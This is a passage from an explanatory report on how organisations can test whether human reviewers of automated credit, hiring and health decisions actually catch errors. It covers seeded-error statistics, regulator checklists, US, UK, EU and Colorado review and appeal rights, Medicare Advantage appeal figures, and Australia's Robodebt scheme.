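The number of seeded errors the bank needs depends on the detection rate it wants to demonstrate. An officer with a true detection rate of 90% would catch 29 out of 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), and an officer with a lower rate would do so even less often. Catching all 29 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% at the conventional 95% confidence level. Catching 28 out of 28 would fall just short, since the probability is 5.2%.

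| Detection rate to demonstrate | Seeded errors needed with none missed | Needed with one missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |

This is a strict test for the officer. An officer who catches 95% of errors in the long run has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a bank that punished every miss would punish many good reviewers for bad luck. An officer who catches 27 has a measured rate of 93%, but that result shows only that the true rate is probably at least about 80%.

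Catching every seeded error also proves nothing about false overrides, because an officer who rejects every recommendation will catch all 29. The bank has to test correct cases as well, and it needs many more of them. An officer must handle 299 correct cases without a false override to support a rate of 1% or less at the same confidence level. Even a 1% rate can cancel all the benefit of a review when the model is good, as the first example showed. The bank can test fewer cases per officer by pooling the results, but the pooled figure describes the team and could hide one very poor reviewer.

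The result of a seeded-error test applies only to the kinds of error planted in it. An officer may catch every mistyped income and still miss every case where the credit file belongs to someone else, so the bank needs a separate set of seeded errors for each kind. The bank will also tend to plant errors it has already thought of. Blind re-review is slower, but it can reveal other kinds.

### Threat images at airports

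Airports have used seeded errors for many years. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who flag the bag get a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let it pass get a message that they missed it. The airport can then see how detection varies by screener and by kind of weapon.

Real bombs are so rare that an airport could hardly measure detection without artificial images of threats. The images also make threats appear more often, so screeners should be less likely to miss one. A bank that regularly plants errors for its officers to find would get some of this benefit too, but it shouldn't expect the same detection rate if it stops planting them.

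The precedent only partly fits hospitals. A projected gun can't harm the passenger, but a seeded error in a live patient record could injure someone if the software failed to remove it. Doctors may also disagree about whether a particular dose is wrong, while everyone agrees that the screener should have flagged the gun. Hospitals would do better to use old or invented cases outside the live record. The NHS breast screening programme already tests its readers regularly on mammograms with known answers, in a scheme called PERFORMS. Readers know that these are tests, so they may behave differently. *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur et al., 2008) compared nine radiologists' work in the clinic with their rereading of the same mammograms in an experiment, and found that they had done better in the clinic.

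Projecting images also tests only one step of airport security. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests included items hidden on the body, which someone checking bags by X-ray couldn't have seen. Similarly, a bank that seeds errors only on the officer's screen would learn nothing about the credit agency's matching or the letter sent afterwards.

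### What regulators ask organisations to measure

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), published in May for the EU's own institutions, covers most of these methods. It asks whether the institution:

- measures the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and reports them to management
- regularly injects anomalies and records how accurately and quickly staff respond
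- audits a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes
- records how often reviewers disagree with one another
- tests staff periodically without the system's help
- analyses every override

This list includes both detection rates and override rates, but only the detection rate indicates whether the review catches errors. The test without the system can show whether staff are losing their skills and whether reviewers do any better with the system than alone.

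The 10% sample in the example is generous for a large institution but inadequate for a small one. At an error rate of 2%, it would contain about 20 errors if the institution made 10,000 decisions, but only about one if it made 500.

The checklist sets no minimum detection rate, and the EDPS describes it as a self-assessment tool, not a formal test of compliance. Under the checklist, institutions should reassess their oversight whenever they update the system. This fits the break-even calculation, because an update can make a useful review harmful. They should also avoid putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The law firm DLA Piper recommends the checklist to companies too.

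The ICO expects similar measures from UK organisations in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance. They should set a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance, document the sample size, log each override with the reason for it, and have a way to re-review decisions in case of "one rogue human reviewer". As an option, the ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. The guidance covers this in only two sentences, so an organisation would have to design the exercise itself.

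Neither document requires seeded errors, and the EDPS limits them to cases where they won't harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. An organisation could follow much of the ICO's guidance by keeping a careful log of overrides and still not know how many errors its reviewers miss.

### How long the logs last

All of these checks except seeded errors depend on old records. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change this period. Banks keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

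The six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough to re-review a sample each quarter, but too short to see how most loans turn out. If an officer approves Anna Berg's loan in January and she stops paying in November, a lender that deleted its logs after six months can no longer examine how the officer reached the decision. A recruiter may also need more than six months of vacancies to see a pattern of discrimination.

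The automatic logs may also leave out information needed to assess the reviewer. A bank that wants to know which documents the officer opened, or what he thought before he saw the score, has to record this deliberately and justify under the GDPR how long it keeps the records. Removing names from the copies used for testing would make a longer retention period easier to defend.

### The US guidance on bank models

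American bank supervisors have moved away from detailed instructions. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws an older bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes comparing a model's outputs with what later happened as part of sound practice. It also keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence and influence to change the model. These experts examine the model as a whole, so they don't replace an officer who checks one applicant. The guidance no longer includes the 2011 instruction to track overrides, though banks can still do so.

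SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. At an American bank, the guidance would cover the model that produces Anna Berg's score but not the language model that drafts her refusal letter. The bank is supposed to work out suitable controls for the letter under its own risk management.

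Even for the score, the guidance has little force. The supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They also plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July.

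### Proof before use

These measures mostly test a review that is already running. Ben Green (2021) argues that public agencies should have to prove beforehand that human oversight works. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. He also argues that such policies can make matters worse by giving a false sense of security and letting agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for flawed systems.

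Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. At present, somebody usually has to show that a review has failed. Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency, so a lack of evidence would count against the system.

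His argument fits the experiments, in which trained, well-meaning professionals often missed errors they had the authority to correct. How to apply the second stage outside government is less obvious. A bank doesn't put its lending software to a public vote, but a financial supervisor or an independent auditor could examine the evidence instead.

The main objection is that agencies would have to run experiments before they knew whether they could use the system, while people continued to wait for loans, benefits or treatment under the old process. Green would limit the requirement to high-stakes uses and let agencies begin with quick experiments on members of the public. Those experiments are cheap, but volunteers can behave very differently from professionals, as the hiring studies showed. An agency can use the experiments to help rule out a bad screen design, but not to establish how well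 its own staff will do.

The time needed for testing seems manageable for a large lender. At five minutes per case, testing an officer on 29 wrong recommendations and 299 correct ones takes about 27 hours, and the lender could spread the cases across a team. An employer that fills four vacancies a year can't run a meaningful test. It would have to rely on trials run by the software's supplier, which has an interest in a good result. The recruiters in those trials would also come from other companies and may have more time. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring suppliers to run shared trials with several customers and publish the results.

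Waiting for proof that a review works harms the people the proof is meant to protect if people working alone make more errors than an AI system with a mediocre reviewer. A fair trial should therefore compare people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The Swedish breast screening trial compared two of these, ordinary double reading and reading with AI, and reading with AI did better. But few employers or hospitals could run a trial of that size.

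A lender might also find that the AI alone makes the fewest errors. In the EU, the lender could remove its loan officers only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applied. If none did, it would have to improve the review until the officers stopped making the results worse.

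## Human review requested after an adverse decision

If the loan officer misses the mistake about the telephone bill, Anna Berg can still point to her bank statement and ask the bank to look again. She will know to do this only if she learns that software influenced the refusal and that the telephone bill counted against her.

Decisions that people contest are also more likely to be wrong than decisions in general, so even a mediocre reviewer can improve the results. Suppose an officer catches 40% of wrong recommendations and reverses 5% of correct ones. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, he introduces more errors than he corrects. If he instead reviews 100 complaints, a third of them justified, he corrects about 13 wrong refusals and reverses about three correct ones.

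### Colorado's procedure

Suppose Anna Berg had applied to a bank in Denver in January 2027. Staney lists the deadlines in the rules that Colorado adopted in November 2026:

1. The bank has 30 days to send her a notice that explains the tool's role in the refusal.
2. If she asks for more information about the tool, the bank has 15 days to answer.
3. If she asks for a human review, the bank must confirm her request within ten days and finish the review within 45 days of receiving it.

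If the bank uses all the time it is allowed and she waits for each answer before taking the next step, the procedure lasts 90 days, plus any days she needs to act.

The bank can't send her to the credit agency instead. Under the October draft, the organisation that makes the decision keeps these duties even if another company runs the tool, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

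Some details of the procedure come from the first draft of the rules, which the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August. His department revised the draft before adopting the rules, so the final wording may differ. Under the draft, citing the bank's "internal standards or policies" in a notice was not specific enough. If a score was a principal reason for the decision, the bank had to state the score and the personal data behind it. The bank also had to name any factor that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580.

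Anna Berg would learn a lot from that. But lenders can adapt their federal credit notices instead, so a refused borrower could receive vaguer reasons than a rejected job applicant.

The August draft also gave her two separate remedies. If she corrected her data, the bank would rerun the decision and send her the result. She could instead ask for a human review and attach new evidence. The reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had, "whenever feasible". Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The National Law Review reports that the October draft also allowed reviewers from outside the company.

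Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review, so a company can't have a second model confirm the first one's answer. The ban probably doesn't cover all software, because the August draft applied it to automated decision-making technology, and the Act's definition of that term leaves out tools that only summarise or organise information.

Two examples in the August draft show how much a review depends on what the applicant writes. In one, a tenant loses her lease because the software counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared her of. She explains this and sends proof, so the reviewer has to consider it. In the other, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, and confirms the refusal without examining the evidence behind the score.

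If Anna Berg wrote only that the refusal was unfair, she could get the store-card review. The software worked correctly with the data it had, so the reviewer would confirm the refusal and the false default would stay in place. She needs to name the telephone bill in her request.

The answer she receives should at least show which kind of review took place. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the August draft required the company to describe the type of review and give reasons specific to her evidence, instead of repeating the tool's general logic. The company also had to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review and the evidence available.

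### When a company may decline

A Colorado company that declines a review as not commercially reasonable has to justify the refusal. The factors in the August draft included cost, staffing, the company's size and whether the harm could be reversed. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The company could rebut this by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible, or that the review couldn't change the result.

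The draft gives housing as an example of a basic need. A store card clearly isn't one, and a loan to repair a roof is somewhere in between. Nobody has tested how expensive a review has to be before a company may decline it. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of the rules' costs, and asked for at least twelve months after the rules were published before the duties began.

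California lets companies choose between letting people opt out of an automated decision and offering them an appeal to a person with authority to overturn it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, companies need to offer neither for a hiring tool used only to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected applicants may therefore have no right to an opt-out or an appeal.

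### The United Kingdom's Article 22C

British law has no exception for reviews that cost too much, but its right to human review covers fewer decisions. Article 22C of the UK GDPR applies only when a significant decision was solely automated. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision, let them give their side and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

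The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says a general privacy notice isn't enough. A refused borrower might need to know which data the system used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The reviewer should have the original facts and the applicant's new evidence. The organisation normally has one month to act, and can take two more if the case is complex. Spot checks don't count as the requested review, because the right to a review belongs to the person who asks for it.

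Article 22C covers only solely automated decisions, so if a British loan officer really considers Anna Berg's application, it gives her no right to a second review, even if he makes a mistake. If he only clicks "confirm", she probably does have that right, but a bank that regards his click as a human decision is unlikely to tell her so.

### The EU's Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem for loans. Article 18 gives consumers the right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The right applies even if an officer signs the decision, because the agency's software still produced the score.

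Anna Berg can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal. When the bank refuses her, it must also tell her about the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. If the refusal was based on a database search, Article 19 requires the bank to name the database, which would lead her to the credit agency, and the categories of data it took into account.

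Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't describe the reviewer's training or independence, so a bank could give the case back to the same officer unless national law prevents it.

Member states had to apply their implementing laws from 20 November 2026. France adopted its version by ordinance in September 2025, with the same starting date. If a country is late, a consumer there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank and would have to rely on the GDPR.

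The GDPR's right to an explanation has become more useful since the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested a company could explain how different data would have changed the outcome. For example, if a company told Anna Berg that her score would have been 530 without the unpaid telephone bill, she would know exactly what to contest.

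### Reasons under American credit law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the score, the main factors that lowered it, the name of the agency that supplied the report and a free copy of her file.

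This works fairly well for an error in the data. After reading "Delinquent credit obligations", Anna Berg would check her credit file, where she would find the telephone bill and could dispute it. But the notice comes with a statement that the agency didn't make the decision and can't explain it, so she may have to deal with two companies.

The reasons help much less if the data is correct but the model has weighed it wrongly. The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Anna Berg could not tell from this that the model had counted her move for a better job against her. She can correct her file and apply again, but neither federal law entitles her to have a person reconsider the loan.

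### Medicare Advantage appeals

The best figures on what happens when people contest a decision come from Medicare Advantage plans. KFF, a health policy research organisation, published the 2024 figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve treatment, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions at least in part.

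Appealed denials are a poor sample of the rest, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, a persistent doctor or an urgent need. The success of four in five appeals therefore doesn't show that four in five denials are wrong. The families suing UnitedHealth over its nH Predict software draw a similar conclusion when they allege a 90% error rate based on successful appeals.

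Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, v the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that would also have been reversed. The share of all denials that would not survive an appeal is then

av + (1 − a)u

In the 2024 figures, 9.3% of denials were appealed and overturned (av). If every unappealed denial was sound, that is also the share of all denials that were unsound. If unappealed denials were unsound as often as appealed ones, the share is 80.7%. The appeal figures can't show which is closer to the truth.

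A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have sent a test result only with the appeal, in which case the denial was reasonable on the evidence the plan had at the time. Even then, the patient's treatment was delayed. KFF's figures also don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't.

Estimating the error rate requires a sample drawn from all denials. The health department's Office of Inspector General (2022) had experts examine such a sample, 250 denials of prior authorization issued by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The year and the standard are different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but 13% is much closer to the bottom of the range than to 80.7%. At that rate, more than half a million of the 4.1 million denials would still be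 wrong.

There seem to be no comparable figures for refused consumer loans. The closest come from a British appeals scheme for small businesses that the largest banks had refused credit. In its first year, 2011–12, firms made about 2,200 appeals and the banks changed roughly 40% of the decisions, according to reports by Russel Griggs, the scheme's independent reviewer. That rate has the same selection problem. For hiring, there seem to be no published figures on how often rejected applicants ask for a review or get the decision changed. E-Verify counts contested mismatches, but these concern permission to work, not an employer's judgment of a candidate.

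### What job seekers want

Job seekers value a way to contest a rejection, but they value a human decision-maker more. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. They varied six features of the systems at random to estimate how much each one affected the choice.

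| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review available after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
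| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The difference stayed within three points, and the team had decided beforehand to treat a change of up to five as negligible. This suggests that people don't want appeals only to correct mistakes, since they would then have valued an appeal more in the system that made more of them.

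Wang and colleagues think that applicants may partly value being treated with respect. They acknowledge other explanations, such as people doubting that appeals work in a system that makes many errors. The choices were hypothetical, and appealing in the experiment took no time or effort. Real applicants might value an appeal less after filling in a form for it.

These job seekers valued adding a human about as much as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections, although the experiment gave them no information about how well that person worked. This should worry anyone who wants reviews to catch errors, because an employer could win applicants' approval with a reviewer who finds none. The job seekers preferred a human who saw the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the candidates it had let through, but by just three points, even though only the first could rescue someone the AI would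 have screened out. The gap didn't grow with the error rate.

A lack of complaints doesn't prove that applicants approve of AI hiring. Of the respondents, 7.8% doubted that it was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

### A cheap error detector, or unpaid work

The case for relying on appeals is that they find errors at very little cost to the company. A reviewer handles about 1.2 appeals for each changed decision at Medicare Advantage's reversal rate, but would need to read about eight randomly chosen denials to find one mistake at the inspector general's error rate. Applicants also supply evidence that the company might never have obtained.

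Employers may have fewer reviews to do than they fear. In one example in Colorado's August draft, an employer interviews ten of 87 applicants. If the other 77 asked for a review as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal denials, the employer would have about nine cases to review. Rejected applicants may ask more often, because a request is easy to send, but many would probably rather spend the time on another application.

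Appeals look cheap partly because applicants do much of the work unpaid. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe how people have to learn what they are entitled to, collect the documents and put up with the stress. These burdens fall hardest on people who are ill, have little money or find official letters hard to read. They may have the most to lose from a wrong refusal and still be the least likely to contest it.

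Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm can result when people have to contest decisions themselves. From 2015, the government used annual tax figures to estimate what benefit recipients had earned in each fortnight, then asked them to disprove the resulting debts, often with payslips that were years old. Many people paid because they couldn't disprove the debts. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The software was simple, but the same risk applies to any system that treats a failure to respond as agreement.

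The objection is decisive against using appeals as the main safeguard, but weaker against having them at all, since abolishing the right wouldn't help the people who don't appeal. Rules can also spare people some of the work of appealing. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial of care, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to file a second appeal.

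A company can also use one person's appeal to help others. The ICO advises organisations to watch for frequent reversals, which may mean the system has a fault. If Anna Berg's bank statement shows that the telephone company failed to report payments in March, the bank should find and reopen other refusals based on that company's records. It should also check a random sample of uncontested refusals, because some of those will have been wrong too.
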